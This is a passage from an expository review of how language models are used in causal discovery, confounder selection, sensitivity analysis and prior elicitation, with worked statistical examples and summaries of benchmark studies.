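Peng and colleagues try to measure how reliable the model is on the problem at hand before letting it influence the result. Their method, CauTion, first runs three discovery algorithms: PC, Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) and CaMML, a Bayesian search. If all three agree about a pair of variables, CauTion accepts their answer. It then estimates how much to trust each source on the disputed pairs.

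1. It selects up to 30 agreed pairs and asks the model about them. The share of answers that match the algorithms becomes the model's estimated accuracy, with separate figures for whether an edge exists and which way it points.
2. It scores each algorithm by how often it agrees with the other two.
3. It gives the model a weight between 0 and 1, w = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³], where m and a are the estimated accuracies of the model and the algorithms.
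4. It takes a weighted vote on each disputed pair, consulting the model only if its answer could change the result.
5. If the graph contains cycles, the model chooses which doubtful arrows to reverse or remove, and the program breaks any cycles that are left.

If the model scores 0.9 and the algorithms 0.8, the model's weight is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.027), or about 0.70. If its weight is above one half, the model's answer determines the result for every pair on which it is consulted. A much smaller weight is often enough to change the result. For example, if the three algorithms are equally accurate and split two to one over whether an edge exists, the model can overturn the majority with any weight above a quarter.

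The next table shows Hamming distances from the true graph, averaged over five simulated data sets of 5,000 rows each. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. An empty graph's distance equals the number of arrows in the true graph.

| Network | True arrows | PC | GES | Model alone, breadth-first | Soft prior (Ban and colleagues) | Orienting open edges (Long and colleagues) | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
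| Insurance | 52 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Water | 66 | 55 | 47 | 54 | 52 | 54 | 39 |
| Alarm | 46 | 14 | 8 | 44 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Barley | 84 | 56 | 54 | 121 | 90 | 61 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 112 | 72 | 40 | 147 | 95 | 72 | 28 |

CauTion did best on all five networks. On the three largest, GES without any language model beat every method that used one except CauTion. The method of Long and colleagues barely improved on PC because it orients the edges in PC's output but can't restore those that PC missed. The choice of statistical algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as adding a language model. CauTion also had the lowest distances when the researchers substituted five other models, from GPT-5.2 down to Llama 3.1 8B. The models may have memorized these published networks, but CauTion was also best or tied for best on a new 15-variable network about airports.

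Other researchers leave the weighing to the language model. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) has the model adjust the weights of the algorithms, which is roughly the reverse of CauTion. Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, put 100 rows of data into GPT-4's prompt. This raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.11 on three small textbook networks, but the answers don't show how much GPT-4 relied on the data and how much on what it learned in training.

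### Is agreement with the algorithms a good measure of trust?

CauTion checks the model against the algorithms' agreement because it has no true graph to use. Peng and colleagues support this with results from Win95pts, a network of 76 variables for diagnosing printer faults. The three algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs, and 99.6% of those answers were right. But only 112 of the 2,850 pairs have an edge, so answering "no edge" every time would be right for 96.1% of them. The 99.6% mostly shows that the algorithms recognise unconnected pairs, and is little evidence of how often they are right when they agree that an edge exists.

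The simulated data also include every common cause, as PC, GES and CaMML all assume, but real data often do not. If a study records ice cream sales and drownings but not temperature, all three algorithms will tend to connect the two. They will get credit for agreeing with one another, and the model will be marked wrong for correctly saying that neither causes the other.

The effect on the weights can be large. Suppose CauTion tests the model on 15 agreed edges and 15 agreed absences, hidden common causes explain five of the edges, and the model is right about all 30 pairs. CauTion would score it at 10/15 on the edges and 15/15 on the absences, for an average of 0.83. If the algorithms score 0.9, the model's weight is 0.37, whereas its true accuracy of 1.0 would have given it a weight of 0.66. Only the higher weight would let the model remove a false edge that all three algorithms draw but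 orient differently.

The estimates are also imprecise. With 30 pairs, a measured accuracy of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the cubes in the formula magnify the uncertainty. The estimate for directions uses even fewer pairs, since it includes only those with an edge.

Directions raise a further problem, because CauTion counts a direction as agreed only if all three algorithms orient the edge the same way. If PC or GES leaves an edge undirected, the pair goes to the disputed set. CauTion therefore estimates the model's accuracy on directions only from edges that the algorithms could orient from data, then applies that estimate to edges that they could not. Peng and colleagues assume that the model knows as much about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Their own results on Alarm and Win95pts cast doubt on this, because letting the model settle every disputed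 pair gave worse graphs than a simple majority vote of the algorithms. They conclude that the model's reliability on those pairs had been overestimated.

A better test would use causal directions that experiments or the timing of events have established in the same field. These don't depend on the algorithms' assumptions, and they can cover edges whose direction observational data would leave undetermined.

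## Can a language model choose the confounders for a study?

A researcher can ask a language model for only the confounders of one effect, such as the effect of heavy drinking on the risk of death, instead of a whole graph. Automatic variable selection is no substitute because, as *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains, it ignores which variable came first and what caused what.

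A model that draws too many arrows is also likely to name too many confounders. Adjusting for the extra variables can seem harmless, even cautious, and popular software encourages it. Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot*, note that packages for estimating treatment effects often assume that the adjustment set is every variable in the data.

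### How an extra variable spoils an estimate

Suppose exercise improves mood in two ways. Each unit of exercise raises mood by 0.2 directly. It also raises sleep quality by 0.5, and each unit of sleep quality raises mood by 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total effect is 0.45. If the analyst adjusts for sleep, which is a mediator, the estimate falls to 0.2 and omits more than half of the benefit. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) describes this as the treatment not getting "credit" for changes it caused.

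Adjusting for a collider can do worse. Suppose that exercise and good mood both lead people to see their friends more often. Write τ for the true effect of exercise on mood, and a and b for the effects of exercise and mood on seeing friends. If the unexplained variation in mood and in seeing friends is equally large, a regression that adjusts for seeing friends gives

estimate = (τ − ab) / (1 + b²).

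With τ = 0.45 and a = b = 1, the estimate is −0.275, so exercise appears to lower mood. If exercise had no effect, the estimate would be −0.5. This false association arises in the same way as the one between drinking and heart disease among hospital patients.

Berrevoets and colleagues report a similar reversal in a data set about sodium and blood pressure, where the true effect is 1.05. With one common estimation method, adjusting for age gave an estimate of 0.97. Also adjusting for proteinuria (protein in the urine) changed it to −0.99. One would expect this if sodium and blood pressure both affect proteinuria, which would make it a collider.

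A third kind of extra variable, such as how far a person lives from a gym, affects only the treatment. Adjusting for it does no harm if the analyst has measured every confounder. But suppose an unmeasured confounder inflates the estimate by 0.1, and distance explains half of the variation in exercise. Adjusting for distance then removes variation unrelated to the confounder, which doubles the bias to 0.2.

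*Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* recommends checking that every variable in the adjustment set was measured before treatment. This rule excludes sleep and seeing friends in the examples above, but not distance to the gym. A useful adviser must therefore both name the real confounders and leave out other variables. A test of whether it leaves them out has to include variables that experts have rejected.

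### The Coronary Drug Project

The fullest test of this kind, Huntington-Klein and Murray's *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024), used models from that year. It took its variables from the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of heart drugs in men who had already had a heart attack, and considered only whether taking the pills as instructed affected survival in the placebo group. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, 32.7% of this group took less than 80% of their pills. Their mortality was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the rest of the group, even though the pills contained no drug.

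People who take their pills faithfully have better outcomes, and the likely explanation is confounding, because they differ from other people in many ways. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo more faithfully even had fewer road and workplace accidents.

Experts have repeatedly tried to list the confounders in this trial. The trial's own researchers published a list in 1980, Murray and a colleague revised it in 2016, and a 2024 study added variables and removed others for which it found no evidence. Huntington-Klein and Murray combined these lists with 60 variables that none of the studies had selected, such as administrative records and side effects of the active drugs, for a total of 172 candidates.

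They asked about each candidate in two ways. In the direct method, they asked whether the variable is a confounder and allowed "not sure" as an answer. In the indirect method, they asked separately whether the variable affects pill-taking and whether it affects death. They counted it as a confounder if the model said it was at least statistically related to both, even without a causal effect. That lenient rule probably accounts for some of the high figures in the third column below.

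| Model | Called confounders, direct | Called confounders, indirect | Same answer in all ten runs, direct | Same answer in all ten runs, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 89.5% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 81.9% | 63.4% | 40.1% |
| o1-preview | 58.7% | 93.6% | one run only | one run only |

With indirect questions, Claude called 80–86% of the expert-selected variables confounders, but also 65–74% of the rejected ones. (Both ranges are below its overall share of 89.5%, so they probably count only the variables that it called confounders in all ten runs.)

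Bayes' rule shows how little such an answer tells a researcher. Take the midpoints, 83% and 69.5%, and a variable that has a 50% chance of being a confounder beforehand. If Claude calls it one, the probability becomes

0.83 × 0.5 / (0.83 × 0.5 + 0.695 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

Even at the most favourable ends of the two ranges, a variable that Claude labels a confounder has only a 57% chance of being one. Without the label, the chance drops to about 36%, so Claude's rejections were more informative than its recommendations, but they were rare. In a study with 100 candidate variables and 30 real confounders, Claude would list about 74 variables, of which 25 would be real confounders. That is 34% of the list, compared with 30% if the researcher had taken all 100.

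When asked directly, however, all three models recognised most of the variables on the 1980 list, but only GPT-4o accepted at least half of those added in 2016. The models were also more likely to accept the variables that the 2024 study had removed than the ones it had added and kept. They may have been repeating older literature. GPT-4o and Claude seemed to know the 1980 paper or commentary on it, since both mentioned confounding in the placebo group when asked a general question about the trial.

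Timing offers another explanation. Many of the 2016 additions are later measurements of variables that the 1980 list included only at the start of the trial, such as diuretic use. The prompts referred to "a certain medication X" without identifying it as a placebo. If X were a real heart drug, it could affect a variable measured during the trial, and a careful epidemiologist might refuse to call that variable a confounder. The variable could also influence whether the patient keeps taking the drug, which would make it a confounder for later doses. Ordinary adjustment cannot handle a variable that is both an effect of the drug and a confounder. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) instead used inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose pill-taking was unusual for someone with their history.

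Cholesterol causes the same difficulty in studies of statins. High cholesterol is a reason to prescribe a statin, and lower cholesterol is a result of taking one. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1 for 15 causal graphs of statins and heart disease. One graph had arrows in both directions between statins and cholesterol, a cycle that could be removed by using separate variables for cholesterol before and after treatment. All three of o1's graphs left cholesterol out. None of the 15 graphs included race, which is in the standard risk score that Aziz and Brookhart used as their checklist. Many of the graphs also mixed mediators in with the confounders.

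### Sensitivity to the order of the options

Huntington-Klein and Murray also repeated the direct question with the "not sure" option listed first instead of last. They had sorted the variables by whether a model called them confounders in all, some, or none of ten runs. After the change, 36.7% of the variables moved to a different category for Claude and 65.7% for GPT-4o.

Part of this movement is chance. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, it will answer yes in all ten runs only about a third of the time, so a variable could change category even if the prompt stayed the same. But chance can hardly explain a move from never to always or back, which 4.6% of variables made with Claude and 16.3% with GPT-4o. A researcher who asked GPT-4o once, with one order of options, would have had no sign that the answer depended on the order.

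### When the model and the experts disagree

All of these scores treat the experts' answers as correct. Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that they cannot prove this, and that a model might be identifying confounders better than the experts did. Murray also co-wrote one of the expert lists. They argue that the models' inconsistency makes it less likely that the models had found confounders the experts missed. This is a good argument where a model changed its answer between runs, but it is weaker for a variable the experts rejected and Claude called a confounder every time, under both orders of the options.

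The Coronary Drug Project offers an unusually good way to compare confounders chosen by experts with those chosen by a model, because a placebo should have little or no effect on mortality. The difference in mortality between participants who took their placebo regularly and those who didn't should therefore fall close to zero after adjusting for a good set of confounders. The 1980 analysis reduced it only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Later analyses, with better variables and statistical methods, reduced it to 2.5. Researchers could apply the same statistical method to the experts' set and a model's set and see which brings the difference closer to zero.

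This comparison would be stronger evidence about whole sets of variables than about single ones. Adding one disputed variable may change the estimate by less than the estimate's margin of error, and a bad variable can move the estimate towards zero by chance when other biases remain. For a treatment that does have an effect, the estimate would have to be compared with the result of a randomised trial in similar patients.

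Evidence that a particular variable is a confounder has to come from outside the language model. Dates can show whether the variable came before the treatment. Experiments, or policy changes that affected only that variable, can show whether it influences both the treatment and the outcome. If it influences only one of them, it isn't a confounder.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the Coronary Drug Project test on models from 2026, although Huntington-Klein and Murray offered their code for that purpose. The closest substitute is in *SurroPilot* (2026), which describes a platform that uses a language model to help analyse clinical trials. Its developers compared four models with experts on a trial of HIV drugs. The experts had chosen ten of the 24 clinical variables in the data for adjustment. The last row below shows the score for choosing all 24.

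| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Every variable | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

On average, GPT-5.4 found almost nine of the ten and added six or seven the experts had left out. It chose each of the two variables the developers considered essential, the patient's initial CD4 count (a measure of immune health) and earlier HIV treatment, in 92 of 100 runs. By the calculation used for Claude, a recommendation from GPT-5.4 would raise a 50% belief to about 65%. That improves on 54%, but the evidence comes from one well-known trial, in a test by the platform's own developers. The trial was also randomised, so nothing confounded the treatment and the outcome. The analysis needed the ten variables only to separate the effect of a later CD4 count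 from other influences on the outcome.

Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk found a similar pattern in *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, presented at a health economics conference in May 2026. They asked AI models for the confounders in a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs and checked the answers against a list of 28 from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines. Claude Opus 4.5 found 25 of them (89%), but its precision was 43%. If precision has its usual meaning here, Claude listed about 58 variables. Gemini 3 found only 12 of the confounders. The general-purpose models also invented or misattributed 22% of their citations.

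The best result came from Regulaido, a system that retrieves information from regulatory databases. It found 89% of the confounders, with 100% precision and no invented references. All three authors work at PHAROS Labs, which appears to sell Regulaido. The precision figure seems to measure only whether the system avoided variables that IQWiG had explicitly excluded. If Regulaido's databases contained IQWiG's paper, the system could have retrieved the answer from it.

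Some of Claude's errors may not be causal mistakes. For example, it wrongly included insurance status, and Wiehe and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of regulatory context. Insurance status could well be a confounder in a country where insurance determines which drug a patient can get.

*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on questions based on a US health survey. Each model faced 20 scenarios in which no causal relationship existed, and every model asserted one at least once. This is a strict standard, since a model that was wrong only 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 scenarios. The study graded confounder identification only as pass or fail and left it out of the overall score, so its results are better evidence about false causal claims in general than about adjustment.

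Some evaluations don't test whether the chosen confounders are right. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025) uses a language model to find confounders in the records of heart patients and reports narrower confidence intervals than other methods give. But a narrow interval shows only that an estimate is precise. In a large enough sample, the estimate of 0.2 in the exercise example would have a narrow interval that excludes the true total effect of 0.45.

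### Suggesting what a study failed to measure

A model may be more useful when extra suggestions do little harm. For example, researchers often want to know whether an unmeasured confounder could explain their result. They can use the model's list of candidates as a starting point for further checks, without automatically adjusting for anything on it.

The reasoning goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some hidden factor caused both. If smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer and smoking had no effect, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

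The E-value turns this argument into a number. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the risk ratio is below 1, researchers invert it first. With RR = 3.6, the E-value is 3.6 + √(3.6 × 2.6), or about 6.66. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of four published studies and asked them to calculate 11 E-values. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all of them right without being given the formula, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. A calculator would do this more reliably, but it cannot name a factor that might be strong enough to explain away the association.

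Xiang and colleagues also asked each model for three unmeasured confounders per study. In one study, people who had ever smoked had 2.13 times the rate of pulmonary fibrosis, scarring of the lungs, which gives an E-value of 3.69. All four models suggested genetic susceptibility and exposure to dust and other hazards at work. Xiang and colleagues judged the suggestions plausible but did not test whether any was strong enough to matter.

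A researcher can calculate how much of the association between smoking and fibrosis a confounder could explain. If the confounder is p times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of fibrosis by q, it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most pq / (p + q − 1). Suppose, with invented numbers, that dusty work is twice as common among smokers and triples the risk. The factor is then 6/4 = 1.5, so adjusting for dust could reduce the observed ratio of 2.13 to no lower than 1.42. Dust could explain much of the association but not all of it. The researcher would have to find the real values of p and q in other studies, and a language model could help with the search if its references were genuine.

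Some of the suggestions may not be confounders. A gene that raises the risk of fibrosis but does not affect smoking does not confound the two. Claude and Gemini also suggested respiratory infections, which smoking can cause. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini suggested whether patients took the drugs as prescribed, which comes after the choice of treatment. A team that measured and adjusted for infections or adherence in its next study could repeat the mediator mistake.

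Adjusting for a sensible list of confounders can still leave bias, as happened in a study of mechanical ventilation in intensive care. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) observe that a confounder must affect the doctor's decision, so the doctor must have had access to it. They propose showing the doctor two patients with similar recorded data and asking why only one was treated, instead of asking for a list.

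To test the idea, the researchers used a small language model trained on clinical notes in place of the doctor. They compared 2,000 pairs of patients. For each medical term that appeared only in the treated patient's notes, they deleted the term and checked whether the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. Of the 20 terms found most often, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, they considered 17 highly plausible confounders.

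Without the new variables, the data implied that ventilation increased deaths among the patients who received it, a conclusion specialists would reject. Adjusting for the new variables did not change the estimate significantly. Plečko and colleagues suspect the notes were too incomplete, since even important conditions appeared in only a minority of patients' notes. The list of variables would still have counted as a success under a plausibility rating like the one Xiang and colleagues used.

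*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to fill in the values of hidden confounders. If the model estimates a patient's income only from variables that the analysis already adjusts for, the estimate adds no new information about that patient. It may help a regression fit better, but it cannot remove confounding that remains after adjusting for those variables.

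### Adjustment sets from a partly oriented graph

The last approach asks the model only about causal directions and lets a program work out the adjustment set. Berrevoets and colleagues built a system of this kind, called CATE-B. A discovery algorithm first finds a class of equivalent graphs. For each edge without a direction, the system retrieves scientific abstracts, and a language model proposes a direction with a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then looks for the adjustment set that relies least on doubtful directions:

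1. It lists the sets that would be valid if every direction in the graph were right.
2. For each set, it reverses the model's arrows one at a time and notes which reversals would make the set invalid. These arrows are critical for that set.
3. It scores each set by its most doubtful critical arrow, with doubt defined as 1 minus the model's confidence, and picks the set with the lowest score.

Suppose a researcher is studying whether heavy drinking causes depression. In the graph, job loss leads to both drinking and isolation, and isolation leads to depression. Adjusting for either job loss or isolation would block the confounding path. The model assigns a 90% probability to job loss leading to drinking, but only 60% to isolation leading to depression, since depressed people may withdraw from others.

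If the second arrow is wrong, isolation is a result of depression, and adjusting for it would bias the estimate. Adjusting for job loss would still be valid. Both choices depend on the first arrow, because if drinking causes job loss, job loss and isolation are both mediators. Job loss therefore has a score of 0.1 and isolation a score of 0.4, and the program adjusts for job loss.

This is a sensible way to use uncertain advice, but it depends on the confidence scores predicting accuracy. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. CATE-B's models also read retrieved abstracts, which may help, but Berrevoets and colleagues do not report how well the models' confidence scores predict accuracy.

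The scoring rule also ignores how many doubtful arrows a set depends on. A set with five critical arrows, each 80% likely to be right, gets a score of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. A set with one critical arrow that is 75% likely to be right gets a worse score of 0.25, and the program would reject it. Averaging the effect estimate over many possible graphs would account for the number of doubtful arrows, but it would take more computation.

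The rule also does not account for edges missing from the graph or confounders missing from the data, and it did not prevent the error in the sodium example, where adjusting for proteinuria reversed the sign of the effect. CATE-B's procedure produced that adjustment set when it used Fast Causal Inference, one of its six discovery algorithms. With the other five, it adjusted for age alone. The published results compare these algorithms with one another and with adjusting for everything, so they do not show whether the language model improved the choice of adjustment set.

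## Can a language model supply prior distributions and effect sizes?

After choosing an adjustment set, a researcher still has to estimate the size of the effect. A study of 20 or 50 people may give only a very imprecise estimate, and a language model's guess could make up for some of the missing data. Researchers usually add the guess as a prior distribution on the treatment's coefficient, which is the change in the outcome for each unit of the treatment with the other variables in the regression held fixed. This prior concerns the effect's size and sign, while the priors on arrows described earlier concern whether an effect exists.

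### How a prior changes an estimate

A normal prior has a mean m, which is the best guess, and a standard deviation s, which expresses how far off the guess might be. If the data give an estimate b with standard error e, Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, one over the square of its spread:

posterior mean = (m/s² + b/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s² + 1/e²)

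Suppose a language model's prior for the effect of exercise on mood has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a small study estimates the effect at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. The two sources have equal weight, so the posterior mean is 0.3. Its 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, which excludes the study's own estimate. The interval is also narrower than either source's alone. The formula for the posterior standard deviation doesn't include the prior mean or the study's estimate, so disagreement between them never widens the interval.

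| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

Tripling the prior's spread moves the posterior mean about as far as lowering the model's guess from 0.5 to 0.2, so the stated spread matters as much as the centre. With standardised variables, it takes roughly 100 participants to get a standard error of 0.1. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore carries about as much weight as data from 100 participants.

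### Asking for a mean and a spread

The simplest method is to describe the variables to the model and ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. Replies vary with the wording, so *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) uses many wordings. A language model rephrases the description of its role ten times and the description of the task ten times, and the 100 combinations serve as prompts. Each prompt yields one normal distribution per coefficient, and the final prior for a coefficient is a mixture of its 100 distributions. The mixture's variance is the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the means, so the prior is wider the more the means differ.

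Their most persuasive test used private data that no model could have memorised. The team predicted urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using 371 labelled days from 78 people. Priors from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 all gave better accuracy than an uninformative prior at every sample size. With these priors and about 15 labels, the predictor was as accurate as it would otherwise have been 220 days later.

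These coefficients are for prediction, though, and may not be causal effects. Waking at night, for example, helps predict an infection because the infection causes the waking. The uninformative prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) was also a weak comparison. On standardised data, it allows implausibly large effects, so many tighter priors would beat it in a small sample.

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, compared older models with six psychology researchers whom another team had interviewed about typical effects in their fields. For the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, most models' priors were centred on 0.2 to 0.25, and GPT-4's on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts'. Several of the models' priors were U-shaped, which makes correlations near the ends of the scale more likely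 than moderate ones.

The spread of the priors depended more on the choice of model than on the subject. When asked about proportions, Mistral 7B occasionally gave priors equivalent to more than 1,000 observations. Selby and colleagues also asked the models for typical December weather in 25 cities and counted how many days of records a simple statistical model needed to beat each reply. In many cases two days were enough, the fewest the method allowed.

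### The November 2026 audit

The most careful test so far is *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026). Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for priors on six benchmarks with 6 to 10 variables each. They fitted regressions to small random samples, usually 100 of each size, and measured the prediction error on other rows.

Their comparison priors were stronger than those in AutoElicit. All of them centre every coefficient on zero, so they use no knowledge of the variables, and they differ in how strongly they pull estimates towards zero. One has a fixed standard deviation of 1. Empirical Bayes sets the standard deviation from the data, using either one value for all the coefficients or one for each. Ridge regression sets the amount of shrinkage by testing different amounts on held-out rows.

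The table shows prediction errors with 20 rows of data. The priors came from Claude, except for the New York data, where they came from Gemini.

| Data set | Fixed zero-centred prior | Best zero-centred prior | Language model's prior | Change from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated outcome | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
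| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, real outcome | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

On the diabetes data set, which AutoElicit also used, the language model's prior cut the error by 13% compared with the fixed prior, but by less than 1% compared with empirical Bayes, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all of the apparent benefit came from shrinking the estimates, which doesn't require a language model.

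The loss on the real California data came from a few extreme houses. Without them, Claude's prior did best, with an error of 0.686 against 0.705 for the best zero-centred prior. The gain on the New York data shrank to 2.2% with 50 rows and disappeared with 100. On a fifth benchmark, about breast cancer, Claude's prior improved predictions and Gemini's made them worse.

Zou and Liu also controlled for memorisation. The New York sales took place between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after both models were trained, so neither could have memorised the rows. For every data set, they asked for priors again with the variable names removed. Claude then gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient. Whatever its priors contributed therefore came from the names, though the test doesn't show whether Claude understood the variables or recalled facts about them.

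Zou and Liu came closer to separating them with three further problems. They generated data from known formulas, such as the one for the pressure drop along a pipe, and described the setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero, but the sizes of the relevant coefficients were off. The prior still reduced the error by 5.4% and 7.2% on two of the problems. Gemini could have remembered the formulas from textbooks, but it could not have looked up these coefficients.

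A broader test used 18 other data sets, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 rows, Gemini's priors beat the best zero-centred prior on six data sets, by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and did worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic data sets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated. The odds may therefore be better for a scientist with a well-described problem, but the possible loss was still much larger than the possible gain.

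### How often the stated intervals contain the truth

In the audit, the models' 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu also cite *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which found that 95% intervals from eleven models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Its 400 questions were about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes or the typical pay for a job in a given place, and not about coefficients or causal effects.

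Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the intervals relative to the estimates, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. The wording of the questions may explain some of the overconfidence. At least one type of question asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population percentage, which could mean the small sampling error of a large survey rather than the model's own uncertainty.

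If the errors were normally distributed, an interval that contains the truth 44% of the time would have to be 3.4 times as wide to reach 95%, and one that contains it 9% of the time would have to be 17 times as wide. In the exercise example, even the smaller correction raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.34 and lowers the posterior mean from 0.30 to 0.13.

Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction to calculate the correction from data. For 30% of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the model's interval. They then used a high percentile of these ratios to rescale the intervals for the other questions, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They say this widened the intervals two to five times, but their formula places the new bounds that multiple of the full original width above and below the estimate, so the new intervals are four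 to ten times as wide.

The method needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. For causal effects, the known answers would be well-established effects from the same field, such as results from randomised trials. Many fields that would benefit from a prior don't have 15 such effects.

Zou and Liu tested two alternatives that need no known answers. One keeps the model's mean but estimates the spread from the data. The other mixes the model's prior with a vague one and uses the data to determine the weight of each. In the exercise example, if the original prior and a vague one (mean 0, standard deviation 1) start with equal weight, the study's result reduces the original prior's weight to 12%, and the posterior mean is 0.12.

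They measured the harm from bad guesses by drawing the true coefficients at random, so that knowledge of the variables could not help. With 20 rows, Claude's prior raised the log-loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, by 0.095 compared with the fixed zero-centred prior. Letting the data set the spread reduced the increase to 0.023, and the mixture reduced it to 0.010. However, on the three data sets in the table where the language model's prior helped, its own spread did 0.5% to 2.5% better than a spread set by the data.

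### Raw associations in place of adjusted effects

Much of the error in the priors' centres arose because the models tended to give each variable's association with the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes the association with the other variables held fixed. On the diabetes data, the models' means correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the one-variable associations but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the regression coefficients.

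A prior taken from a language model can bring back confounding that a causal analysis has adjusted for. Suppose that exercise raises mood by 0.1, income raises it by 0.5, and exercise and income have a correlation of 0.8, all in standardised units. Studies that ignore income will estimate the effect of exercise as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A language model that has learned from those studies may return 0.5 as its prior mean. If a new study adjusts for income and estimates 0.1, combining the prior and the new estimate with equal weight gives 0.3, which restores half of the bias that the adjustment removed.

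Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. Zou and Liu gave Gemini the correlations between the variables and told it to hold the other variables fixed when considering each one, but on the California data its answers still followed each variable's separate association with the outcome.

### Coefficients for a given graph

Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, asked language models for coefficients when the causal graph is already known, using seven published graphs with 4 to 13 variables. For each variable, the prompt lists its direct causes with their units and possible ranges, and the model writes a linear equation. If the equation could produce impossible values, a program sends it back for another try. The reference coefficients are mostly other researchers' estimates from data, so they may contain errors.

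The main measure compares the relative sizes of the coefficients within each equation. For one equation, a perfect match scores 0 and a complete reversal of signs scores 2. The squared scores are then added across equations. GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 on a four-variable graph about food security but 1.96 on a 12-variable graph about credit cards, where the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00. No model was best throughout. The three larger models gave varying answers to identical prompts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

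Yamaoka and colleagues then added one false arrow at a time to the credit-card graph, such as one from owning a home to spending. A model could correct for the false arrow by setting its coefficient to zero.

| Model | Original graph | With one false arrow (range over four graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.24–1.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.55 | 1.70–2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.05 | 2.06–2.48 |
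| GPT-5.4 | 1.96 | 0.90–1.74 |

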